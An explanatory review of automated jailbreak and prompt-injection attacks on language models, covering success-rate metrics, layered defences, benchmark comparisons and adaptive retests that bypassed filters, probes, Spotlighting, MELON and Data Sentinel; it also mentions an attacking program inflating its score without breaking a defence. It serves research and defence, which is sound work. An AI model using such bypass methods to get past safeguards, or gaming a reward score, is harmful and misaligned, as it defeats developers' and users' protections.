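# Why no single defence stops automated jailbreaks, and what that means for layered safety

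## Jailbreaks, safeguards and how success is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for things like working malware or instructions for making a weapon. This training suppresses the answer more reliably than it removes the model's ability to give it, and users have found many ways to word a request so that the model doesn't refuse. At first people did this by hand. Programs now do it too, trying thousands of wordings against a safeguard (any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help) and counting how often one gets through. Researchers who test safeguards one at a time keep finding attacks that beat them, so developers have started combining several. How much protection this adds depends on what each safeguard can detect and on what testers count as a successful jailbreak.

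Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formally define a jailbreak in *SoK*, a survey of the field. An attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into a different prompt. The model answers, and a judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether the answer fulfils the original request. The judge does not see the transformed prompt, because that prompt may no longer resemble the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on monitors for Google's models, similarly counts an attack as successful only if the monitor fails to flag it and the answer is harmful when judged against the original request. Without the second condition, an attack could count as successful after merely turning a harmful question into a harmless one.

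Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and a model that reads the material on a user's behalf follows them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by whose wishes the attack defeats, the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. The blogger Simon Willison (2024) complained that people confused the two terms, and usage still varies. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, class jailbreaks as one kind of prompt injection. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes them as attacks by the system's own user and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that arrive through outside material. The difference matters when judging defences, because reminding the model what its user asked for may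 help against a hidden instruction but is useless when the user is the attacker.

### One request through a safeguarded system

Suppose a user wants help building a phishing site and disguises the request as something innocent. In a system with every common safeguard, the message first goes through an input filter, a separate classifier that either blocks the message or lets it pass. The filter checks only the user's message, so a request whose harm would show only in the answer can look ordinary.

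The system may then modify the prompt by paraphrasing it, splitting it differently into tokens (the word fragments that models process) or adding safety instructions around it. These changes are meant to disrupt disguises that depend on exact wording or to make the model more cautious, and they involve no judgement about the user. NIST warns that changing the user's input can be expensive and can make the model perform worse.

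The next safeguard is the model's refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. The model's input includes the whole conversation and the developer's instructions, but NIST describes two ways refusal can still fail. Safety training does not cover some inputs that the model can understand, such as text in a rare language. Other inputs create a conflict between the model's tendency to follow instructions and its tendency to refuse.

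While the model processes the message, a small classifier called an activation probe can read the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes to produce each word. The hope is that the probe will detect disguised requests that a check of the text would miss, since the model has to work out what the user wants before it can help. The probe reuses computation that the model has already done.

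The output filter checks the answer, where the disguise of the question matters less because harmful instructions have to appear in a form the user can use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system, built by the AI company Anthropic, that pairs an input filter with an output filter that checks the answer as the model writes it. The input filter is also meant to catch attempts to get round the output filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that also uses probes.

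Account monitoring works on a longer timescale than filters that check a single exchange. It can detect, for example, that an account made forty blocked attempts before one got through. NIST lists banning the user, checking identities and limiting the number of queries as possible responses. Luo and Han divide defences into six stages and Xu and colleagues into five, but both lists end with the model's answer and neither includes account monitoring. Tests built on such lists measure what happens to individual messages, although a company can also act against the person who keeps sending them.

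### How programs search for jailbreaks

An attack is automated when a program proposes a prompt, scores the response and uses the score to revise its next prompt. NIST describes a common arrangement in which one model writes the attacks, a second is the target and a third, the judge, scores the responses. The program only needs to send queries to each model, and no person has to intervene between rounds.

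The families of attack differ mainly in how they revise:

- Gradient-based attacks calculate from the model's internals which small changes to the text would make a compliant answer likelier.
- Search-based attacks keep a pool of prompts, vary them, and retain the variants that score best.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train the attacking program itself, rewarding it whenever its prompts do well.
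- Model-written attacks have a language model draft prompts in ordinary prose and rephrase them when the target refuses.

The labels overlap, since the search attack that Nasr and colleagues use gets its variations from a language model and their reinforcement-learning attack trains one. They consider gradient methods still unreliable against language models, because text comes in discrete units and a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Gradient methods can also require many queries. One well-known example makes 512 at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to tune a suffix of 20 tokens. People remain serious competition for automated attacks, and Nasr and colleagues treat human red-teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) as a separate attack family.

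An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With full access, often called white-box access, they can inspect the model's parameters and compute gradients. With only query access, they send text and get text back, like anyone using a commercial chatbot. Some interfaces also return the probabilities the model gave to each token, which help an automated search for jailbreaks. Attackers without full access to a closed model can still develop a prompt on a model whose parameters are free to download and then try it on the closed one. NIST notes that such attacks do transfer.

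In a static attack, the tester fixes the prompts in advance, usually taking them from an existing collection. An adaptive attack changes in response to the particular defence, usually over many tries. Nasr and colleagues take their standard from computer security, where evaluators assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has ample computing power, because a defender has to commit to a design that the attacker can then study. Testing a defence against a list of old prompts shows only whether it can stop those prompts, which its builders may well have seen while designing it.

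### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, under stated rules. A great deal turns on the rules. Take G goals and N attempts at each, and let x(g, n) equal 1 if the judge finds the answer to attempt n at goal g harmful, and 0 if not. Luo and Han distinguish, among others, these two versions:

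Average ASR = (sum of x(g, n) over all goals and attempts) ÷ (G × N)

Any-attempt ASR = (number of goals with x(g, n) = 1 for at least one n) ÷ G

The invented results below, for four goals and five attempts at each, show how far apart the two can lie.

| Goal | Try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 | Try 4 | Try 5 | Broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
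| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Four of the twenty attempts succeed, so the average ASR is 20%. Three of the four goals are achieved at least once, so the any-attempt ASR is 75%. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have reported 0%. All three figures are correct because they measure different things.

Some published comparisons measure success differently for each method. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study used the best of 392 responses per goal for its own method but only a single response for the rival. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

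Even a small chance of success per try becomes a large one over many tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a safeguard stops 999 tries in 1,000, p is 0.1%, and the attacker's chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 tries, about 63% after 1,000, and more than 99% after 5,000. A program can easily make 1,000 tries, which would take a person a long week.

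The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose that on one system each try has a 0.1% chance of success for every goal, while on another each try has a 10% chance for one goal in a hundred and no chance for the rest. Both have an average ASR of 0.1%, but after 1,000 tries per goal, attackers will have achieved about 63% of the goals on the first system and only 1% on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied how randomly Llama 2, a small open model, chose its words. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because more requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a slight one.

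An attacker may not need to disguise a harmful request, because repeating it can be enough. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to a version of Llama 2 in their original wording. When they sent each request once, none of their three judges counted any answer as harmful. When they sent each request 100 times at a default setting, the model gave at least one harmful answer for half the requests, according to a model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. An informal check by hand put the share at 42%. This version of Llama 2 is small and old by current standards, so the percentages do not carry over to deployed systems, but they give a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues reasonably ask that any new jailbreak scored on its best of many tries should first beat plain repetition.

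The same experiments show how much the measured success rate depends on the judge. When Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into little-used languages, the success rate was 96.0% according to a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to the model that scored the content of the answers. For one target, 31 of the 50 answers reviewed had only translated the request back into English. A judge's mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, then after 100 independent tries per goal, about 63% of goals will be counted as broken even if the system never gave a harmful answer.

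Using the same judge for every system does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems are each jailbroken half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge overcounts jailbreaks for one system and undercounts them for the other, so the first appears to fail 60% of the time and the second 46%.

### Four senses of "effective"

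A developer who calls a safeguard effective may mean that it blocks known attacks. This protection is useful because many would-be attackers copy prompts they find online. Developers can check for it with static tests, which take little effort.

The claim that a safeguard blocks adaptive attacks is much stronger, and it is easier to refute than to support. One successful attack refutes it, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was not good enough or gave up too soon. Results should therefore be reported with the amount of effort the attacker made.

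A safeguard can also be judged more narrowly, by whether it stops universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". *Constitutional Classifiers* focuses on these. A safeguard can do well by this standard and still let some harmful answers through. That may be acceptable, because someone who wants help with a long technical project needs many answers, and having to find a new jailbreak for each one is a real obstacle.

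Finally, a safeguard may be effective because it makes an attack take more time, skill or money, even if a determined attacker eventually succeeds. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set these demands aside and ask whether a defence can be broken at all. They hold that a defence is not secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. That seems the right test for a claim of robustness, but it is too strict a test of usefulness, because a day's work on expensive hardware will deter many people.

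All four claims also need a false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. Without it, a filter that blocks every request would count as effective in all four senses.

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means placing several safeguards in series, so that one can catch what another misses. The term comes from the military, and engineers adopted it for systems whose failure would be disastrous. At nuclear power plants, for example, operators try to prevent fires, detect and put out those that start anyway, and make sure the reactor can still shut down safely if a fire gets out of control.

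The usual picture of layered defence comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied the causes of accidents. He compared an organisation's protections to slices of Swiss cheese stood one behind another. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up and a hazard passes through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts this approach with a "unitary" one, which looks for a single extremely dependable technique, and favours layers, arguing that no such technique exists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) use the cheese diagram for AI in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a synthesis with advisers from 30 countries. Their slices are training, safeguards at deployment, monitoring after deployment, and society's ability to absorb harm. They call all current techniques flawed and expect layering to give much stronger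 protection.

The Swiss cheese model of accidents needs some care when applied to attacks. The holes in different layers of defence rarely line up by chance, but an attacker searches for a place where they do, and an automated attacker can search many times.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if layers of defence fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their separate miss rates. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%, a hundredfold improvement on a single filter. But as in the repetition example, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent tries, so it is still worth limiting the number of tries. The calculation also holds only if the filters fail independently, and NIST cautions that detection systems may fail on the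 same inputs as the models they monitor. If all three filters miss the same 10% of attacks, together they still miss 10%, the same as one filter alone.

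## Benchmarks that pit many attacks against many defences

Researchers who propose a defence or an attack choose what to test it against. A benchmark can remove that choice by running many attacks against many models and defences, using the same harmful requests and the same judge throughout. The results form a grid with an attack success rate in each cell. A defence that worked against everything would have low rates across its whole row.

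*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 automated attacks on 33 models and defences. Earlier evaluations drew requests from different sources and scored answers differently, so nobody could compare their results. HarmBench's requests range from cybercrime and misinformation to chemical and biological harm, and some embed the harmful request in a realistic context. The team trained a classifier to score answers as people would. It agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026).

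In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues found that every attack did poorly on some models and every defence let some attacks through. They also trained a model on automated attacks, and it resisted GCG, a gradient-based attack, better than any earlier defence had. Later researchers have reused HarmBench's requests and classifier, but the benchmark tested many more models than defences.

### Four later grids

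Four later studies added defences. PandaBench (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers the most models. It uses one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write the text for every attack and defence that needs a model's help, so that differences in the results would come from the methods. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers fewer models but tests its eight defences both one at a time and all together. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has the longest list of defences and tests them all on Vicuna-7B, an old open model. A 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues includes its own grid.

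| Study | Attacks | Defences | Models attacked | Models tested with defences | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 19 | 9 | 49 | 49 | 100 |
| Chu and colleagues | 17 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 160 |
| Chen and colleagues | 19 | 29 | 14 | 1 | 342 |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 | 5 | 10 | 2 | taken from HarmBench |

All four reached much the same conclusion as HarmBench. In PandaBench, defences typically cut the attack success rate by a third to a half, and no defence was best in every respect. The strongest tended to have substantial drawbacks. Some used up to five times as many tokens as the undefended model, and some made answers to ordinary requests as much as 25% worse. Xu and colleagues found that Aligner, which has a second model rewrite each answer, added a delay of about 30 seconds, while a short safety reminder in the prompt added a little over one second.

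### How the ranking changes with the attack

The perplexity filter is the simplest example of why a defence can stop one attack and miss another. It blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable. GCG adds endings that look like gibberish to its prompts, and the filter cut its success rate from 57% to 9% in JailbreakRadar and from 58% to 3% in TeleAI-Safety. PAIR uses a language model to write its prompts, so they are in ordinary prose, and the filter left its success rate unchanged at 64% in JailbreakRadar.

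Other defences have less obvious blind spots. The table below shows how three of the 29 defences that Chen and colleagues tested on Vicuna-7B performed against PAIR and two other attacks. C-AdvIPO trains the model on artificial attacks, SelfReminder adds safety instructions to the prompt, and Prompt Guard is an input filter from Meta. The other two attacks are Morpheus, which adapts over several turns of conversation, and DRA, which disguises the request.

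| Defence | Morpheus | DRA | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| C-AdvIPO | 1% | 55% | 26% |
| SelfReminder | 59% | 1% | 42% |
| Prompt Guard | 50% | 24% | 1% |

Each defence performs best against one of the attacks. Of the 29 defences, C-AdvIPO had the best result against Morpheus and the worst against DRA. A developer who had tested only against Morpheus would have picked it and left the model open to DRA. Some attacks also got past all 29 defences. One that does little more than reword the request succeeded 54% of the time with no defence and at least 35% of the time against every defence.

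Xu and colleagues report their results as a defence success rate, which is the share of an attack's successes that a defence removes:

Defence success rate = (ASR without the defence − ASR with it) ÷ ASR without the defence

By this measure the best defence tested was Hidden State Guard, an activation probe that checks the prompt before any answer appears. It removed at least 96% of successes for 11 of the 13 attacks on both models tested. The exceptions were ActorBreaker, which spreads a request over a conversation, and MultiJail, which translates the request into other languages. Against MultiJail on Mistral 7B, Hidden State Guard removed only 20% of successes, while SelfReminder, a far cruder defence, removed 78%.

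That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine defences, because the weaker safeguard caught much of what the stronger one missed. Choosing only the defences with the best average scores would be a mistake, since one with a mediocre average may stop attacks that the others miss.

### Eight defences at once

Of these grids, JailbreakRadar has the most direct evidence on combinations. LAA, which combines a hand-written template with random search, had been the most successful attack in the study, but Prompt Guard on its own cut its success rate from 87% to 0%. The same filter hardly affected the success rates of PAIR (64% to 56%) and TAP, a similar attack that explores several lines of rewording at once (65% to 59%).

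Chu and colleagues then ran all eight defences together. LAA's success rate stayed at 0%, but PAIR still succeeded 16% of the time and TAP 19%. DrAttack, which breaks a request into innocent-looking parts, succeeded 36% of the time. Chu and colleagues explain that attacks like LAA start from a small stock of existing prompts, so the prompts they produce are similar and a classifier can learn to recognise them. PAIR and TAP write a new prompt for each question, and the results look more like what ordinary users write.

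The combination was clearly better than any single defence, the best of which left PAIR with a 33% success rate, about twice the combined figure. But the combination fell well short of what eight independent defences would achieve. Multiplying together the shares of PAIR's successes that each defence lets through gives an expected success rate of about 5%, a third of the rate that Chu and colleagues measured. The calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over nine models. Still, some shortfall is to be expected, since three of the defences are versions of the same filter, Llama Guard.

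The 16% may also overstate the danger. Many of the 160 questions concern tasks that companies prohibit but models readily perform, such as political campaigning. Without a jailbreak, the nine models answered 42% of the questions on average. Some of PAIR's remaining successes may therefore be answers to mild questions that a filter for dangerous content isn't designed to block.

### Why the grids disagree

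The studies agree that no defence works everywhere, but they often disagree about where each one works. For example, Shen and colleagues rank paraphrasing the prompt among the most robust defences, while Chen and colleagues call it one of the weakest.

The results for Prompt Guard are stranger still. In JailbreakRadar it stopped LAA completely and barely affected PAIR. TeleAI-Safety found nearly the reverse, with LAA's success rate falling only from 72% to 69% and PAIR almost completely stopped. The choice of target model can't explain the difference for LAA. JailbreakRadar's 0% is an average over nine models that include Vicuna-7B, the model behind the TeleAI-Safety figures, so the rate on Vicuna-7B must also have been close to 0%. More likely, the two teams generated different prompts under the same attack name or set up the filter differently. Prompt Guard classifies text as harmless,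 an injection or a jailbreak, so testers have to decide whether to block suspected injections as well as jailbreaks. That choice could greatly affect the results for prompts like PAIR's.

A published success rate for "Prompt Guard against LAA" therefore measures one team's version of each. Figures from different grids differ for four other reasons.

Chen and colleagues had 19 judges score the same attacks on Vicuna-7B. For PAIR, the success rate ranged from 2% to 98% depending on the judge. For AutoDAN, all 19 judges gave a rate between 49% and 51%, so the disagreement depends heavily on the kind of answer an attack produces. Changing the judge can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. GPT-5 scored PAIR at 97% and DRA at 88%, whereas HarmBench's classifier scored PAIR at 18% and DRA at 90%.

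Shen and colleagues measured agreement answer by answer with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.07 and 0.13 when a judge that only looks for refusal phrases was compared with each of three language-model judges. The absence of a refusal was therefore a very poor guide to whether an answer was harmful. The language models agreed moderately well with one another, although all three had the same instructions.

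Xu and colleagues checked automated judges against human labels. A panel of several model agents, which examine an answer from different angles, estimated an attack success rate within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure. A single model asked for a yes or no was off by 11.66 points, and Llama Guard by 8.33. The single models tended to misjudge answers that opened with a compliant phrase or set harmful content in a story. But Llama Guard ran 47 times faster than the panel. Panels also differ from one another. The one that Chen and colleagues developed was among the strictest of their 19 judges and put PAIR's success rate at 2%.

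The benchmarks differ in how readily models answer their requests undisguised. Chen and colleagues kept only requests that well-trained models consistently refuse. JailbreakRadar uses a broader set, and Llama 3.1 answered 39% of those questions when asked directly, while the average attack succeeded only 26% of the time. Asking plainly would often have worked better on that model, because the disguise itself could trigger a refusal. For questions about illegal activities, attacks worked better, as they usually do. Averaged over all nine models, they succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 3% for plain questions.

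Chu and colleagues allowed most iterative attacks up to 50 revisions per question, and the gradient-based ones 500 steps. One attack leaves the question unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They counted this attack as successful if any of 50 answers was harmful, but scored every other method on a single answer for each prompt it tried. The attack came third of 17, and the extra answers must have helped.

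How well a defence works depends on the model it protects. Xu and colleagues found that SelfReminder stopped an average of 91% of otherwise successful attacks on Llama 3 8B, but only 31% on Mistral 7B. They suspect that Mistral's own safety training was too weak for a reminder to help much. Attack success varies just as much between targets. One adaptive attack succeeded 99% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and never on OpenAI's o1-mini. The newest models in any of the four grids date from 2025, and three of the four grids cover defences mainly or only on older models. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but results will probably still depend on the target.

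These differences make it risky to compare defences' scores across grids. Comparisons within a single grid are more reliable because the requests and the judge stay the same, though the judge may still favour one kind of attack.

### Filters against attacks aimed at the bare model

Most published attack success rates are measured on a model alone, although companies usually deploy models with filters. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran ten well-known jailbreak attacks with 417 harmful requests and passed the resulting prompts and answers through a range of filters, including Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and OpenAI's moderation service. Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter.

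Their central measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts in which a filter flags neither the prompt nor the answer. An attack succeeds only if it passes the filter and gets a harmful answer, so its success rate on the whole system can't exceed the pass rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack called ReNeLLM succeeded 56% of the time without a filter. Llama Guard let through only 6% of ReNeLLM's attempts, so the attack can succeed at most 6% of the time on the filtered system. Judging a product that has the filter by the 56% figure alone would badly overestimate the risk.

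Xin and colleagues also found that two filters, GradSafe and InjecGuard, have opposite blind spots. GradSafe looks for telltale patterns in the model's gradients, and InjecGuard is a classifier trained to spot injected instructions. The pass rates below are for two attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. CodeChameleon presents the request as a programming task, and AdvPrompter uses a specially trained model to write an addition to the prompt.

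| Filter | CodeChameleon | AdvPrompter |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 100% | 3% |
| InjecGuard | 0% | 61% |

Each filter is almost useless against one attack and very good against the other. A system with both would have stopped all the CodeChameleon attempts and at least 97% of the AdvPrompter ones. This is much better evidence for layering than a high average score, because it shows that the two filters miss different attacks.

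Nearly every attack is detected by at least one filter, but this doesn't identify a single filter that a developer could rely on. The developer has to choose one before the attack arrives, or else run many and accept the false positives of each. To measure these errors, Xin and colleagues paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. They conclude that filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and allowing harmless requests.

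The more serious caution is that the attacks did not adapt to the filters. Xin and colleagues aimed them at the model and only afterwards checked the results against the filters. Adapting might weaken an attack, since they found that the attacks which best evaded detection tended to be less successful at getting harmful answers. Xu and colleagues come closer to a real contest, as they describe a set-up in which the attacking program revises its prompts based on the defended system's responses. But their attacks are general-purpose methods that nobody redesigned for the specific defence. When researchers did redesign their attacks for each of twelve published defences, most of the low success rates originally reported for those defences no longer held.

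## Twelve published defences retested by adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues retested twelve recent defences that rely on quite different ideas. For each one, they chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. The attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against ten of the twelve, although most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported success rates near zero. Most of the 14 researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They released their results in October 2025 and presented them at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

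Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against prompt injection. They regard jailbreaks and prompt injection as versions of one problem, and their reinforcement-learning attack worked for both. Still, the study provides less evidence about jailbreaks than its headline figure suggests, particularly because it didn't test any filters against them.

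### What the attackers had to work with

The attackers knew how each defence worked and had ample computing power. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model had no safety training and received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. It ran 32 sessions of five attempts at each target, and learned from its scores between sessions. In the search attack, which used up to 800 queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10. When the target had a filter, the search program also received the filter's confidence that the text was malicious, which few real attackers can get. The team used a gradient-based attack only on RPO.

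They checked the successes by hand, because a program rewarded for a high score may raise it without breaking the defence. One did so during the tests of a defence called StruQ.

### Defences in the prompt and in training

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching defend against prompt injection by changing the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that show the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model keeps following it. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email and travel booking while an attacker plants text in what it reads. AgentDojo's own static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

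The 1% figure makes Spotlighting look more effective than it is, because it comes from a model that was already trained against injections. The static attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so the defence did very little even against an old attack.

RPO, the third prompting defence, targets jailbreaks by adding text to the prompt to make the model refuse harmful requests. This text was tuned with gradients against existing attacks. On HarmBench's requests, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient-based attack 96%.

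Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks to teach it to resist new ones. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, and the reinforcement-learning attack beat it on every HarmBench request tested. StruQ and MetaSecAlign do it for prompt injection. StruQ failed in every case tested. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to training on attacks generated in advance. In image recognition, training on attacks has given real protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and then only against attacks of the same type.

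### Filters and hidden checks

The four filters were Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% against the other three. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office text. A filter strict enough to block them would also block many harmless messages, and these filters already had a high false positive rate. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and they stop unsophisticated attackers.

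The last two defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has presumably hijacked the model. The original paper reported that Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks. In the retest, the attackers got past the check and made the model do their task instead of the user's. It did their task about as accurately as an undefended model.

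MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for it probably came from the material the agent read, not from the user. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time once the attacking program knew the design. Keeping the design secret therefore gave only limited protection.

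### Comparing the defences

These figures come from different benchmarks, models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues agree, and say they only wanted to show that the published evaluations were misleading. One good attack on each defence is enough for that. But seven of the defences faced the same search attack on the same tasks, so those results can be compared. The figures below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column is the median number of queries before the first success, excluding cases where the attack failed.

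| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

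MELON and PIGuard both looked perfect in the static test, but the search attack beat both most of the time. PIGuard was the most resistant, but the agent it protected completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

The attack was less successful on GPT-5 Mini. It succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues think a bigger search would succeed there too, which is plausible, but they didn't run one. The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who used it to test a new defence on that model would have learned nothing from the 0% success rate.

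### People against programs

The team also ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and together they beat all 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded to their text, but they didn't know whether a defence was in place. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

Contestants and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. But the human figure combines the attempts of many people, often hundreds, while the program had one run at each scenario with no restarts. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. A single run of the search was therefore about as good as a strong contestant, and a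 large group of people was better than either.

Most individual submissions to the contest failed. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of submissions that worked from 11.1% to 0.4%, a large effect that wouldn't show up in a count of the challenges that somebody eventually beat. Other results are harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions worked with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Spotlighting probably didn't weaken the model that much. Contestants differed in skill and chose how much effort to put into each challenge, so the two groups may not be comparable.

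### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers had been through all this before with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but that a classifier gets wrong. If f is the classifier, x the original image and y its correct label, then x′ is an adversarial example when

distance(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

where ε is the largest change allowed. A common limit is 8 steps of brightness per pixel, on a scale of 255.

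Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference, whose developers claimed they worked even against an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven of them disrupted the gradients that attackers use to work out which pixels to change, for example by adding random steps. The classifiers were as easy to fool as before, but the usual method of finding the right changes no longer worked. Athalye and colleagues found ways to estimate the missing gradients and broke six of these defences completely and one partially. The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples. The better of these still classified 47% of images correctly under attack, in line with its developers' claims.

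By 2020, nearly all developers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen more defences from top conferences and still got past every one, using only well-known techniques. Developers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one, and the successful attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Some of the defences combined many components, but defeating one or two was often enough, so a complicated defence can have fewer effective layers than it appears to.

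Defending models against adaptive attackers remains an open problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a study of attacks on models that can see images, reviews the defences that have survived adaptive testing. It finds that training on adversarial examples works less well as models grow and makes them less accurate on normal images. Some other defences have a mathematical guarantee, but usually only against changes even smaller than those people fail to notice.

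This history makes the 2025 results less surprising, although it isn't fully independent evidence. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both image studies and the retest, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote two of the three. The overlap is a reason to want replications by other groups, but it gives little reason to doubt the findings. The 2020 team published its code, and the developers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked.

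Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models are harder to defend than image classifiers, because an attacker can write anything and "harmful" has no formal definition. Language models are also harder to attack automatically. Gradient-based attacks on image classifiers work better than anything a person could do by hand, but the best attacks on language models often come from people. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an image classifier.

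Tramèr and colleagues also wrote that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking AI agents to break image defences without help. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. An agent with a stronger model broke 21% of the real defences. These figures date from March 2025, and AI has become much better at programming since, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do today.

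### Budgets and layers

Another objection is that no real attacker has unlimited resources. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set resource limits aside, but their search attack still used a modest number of queries. It stopped at 800, and the median number needed for a success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence.

This objection applies better to the feedback the attackers received. Someone who plants instructions on a web page usually can't see what an agent does after reading them, and Rando and colleagues note that this makes an attack much harder to refine. Someone attempting a jailbreak can read every answer, so defenders can rely less on limited feedback there, although a company may notice the repeated attempts and close the account.

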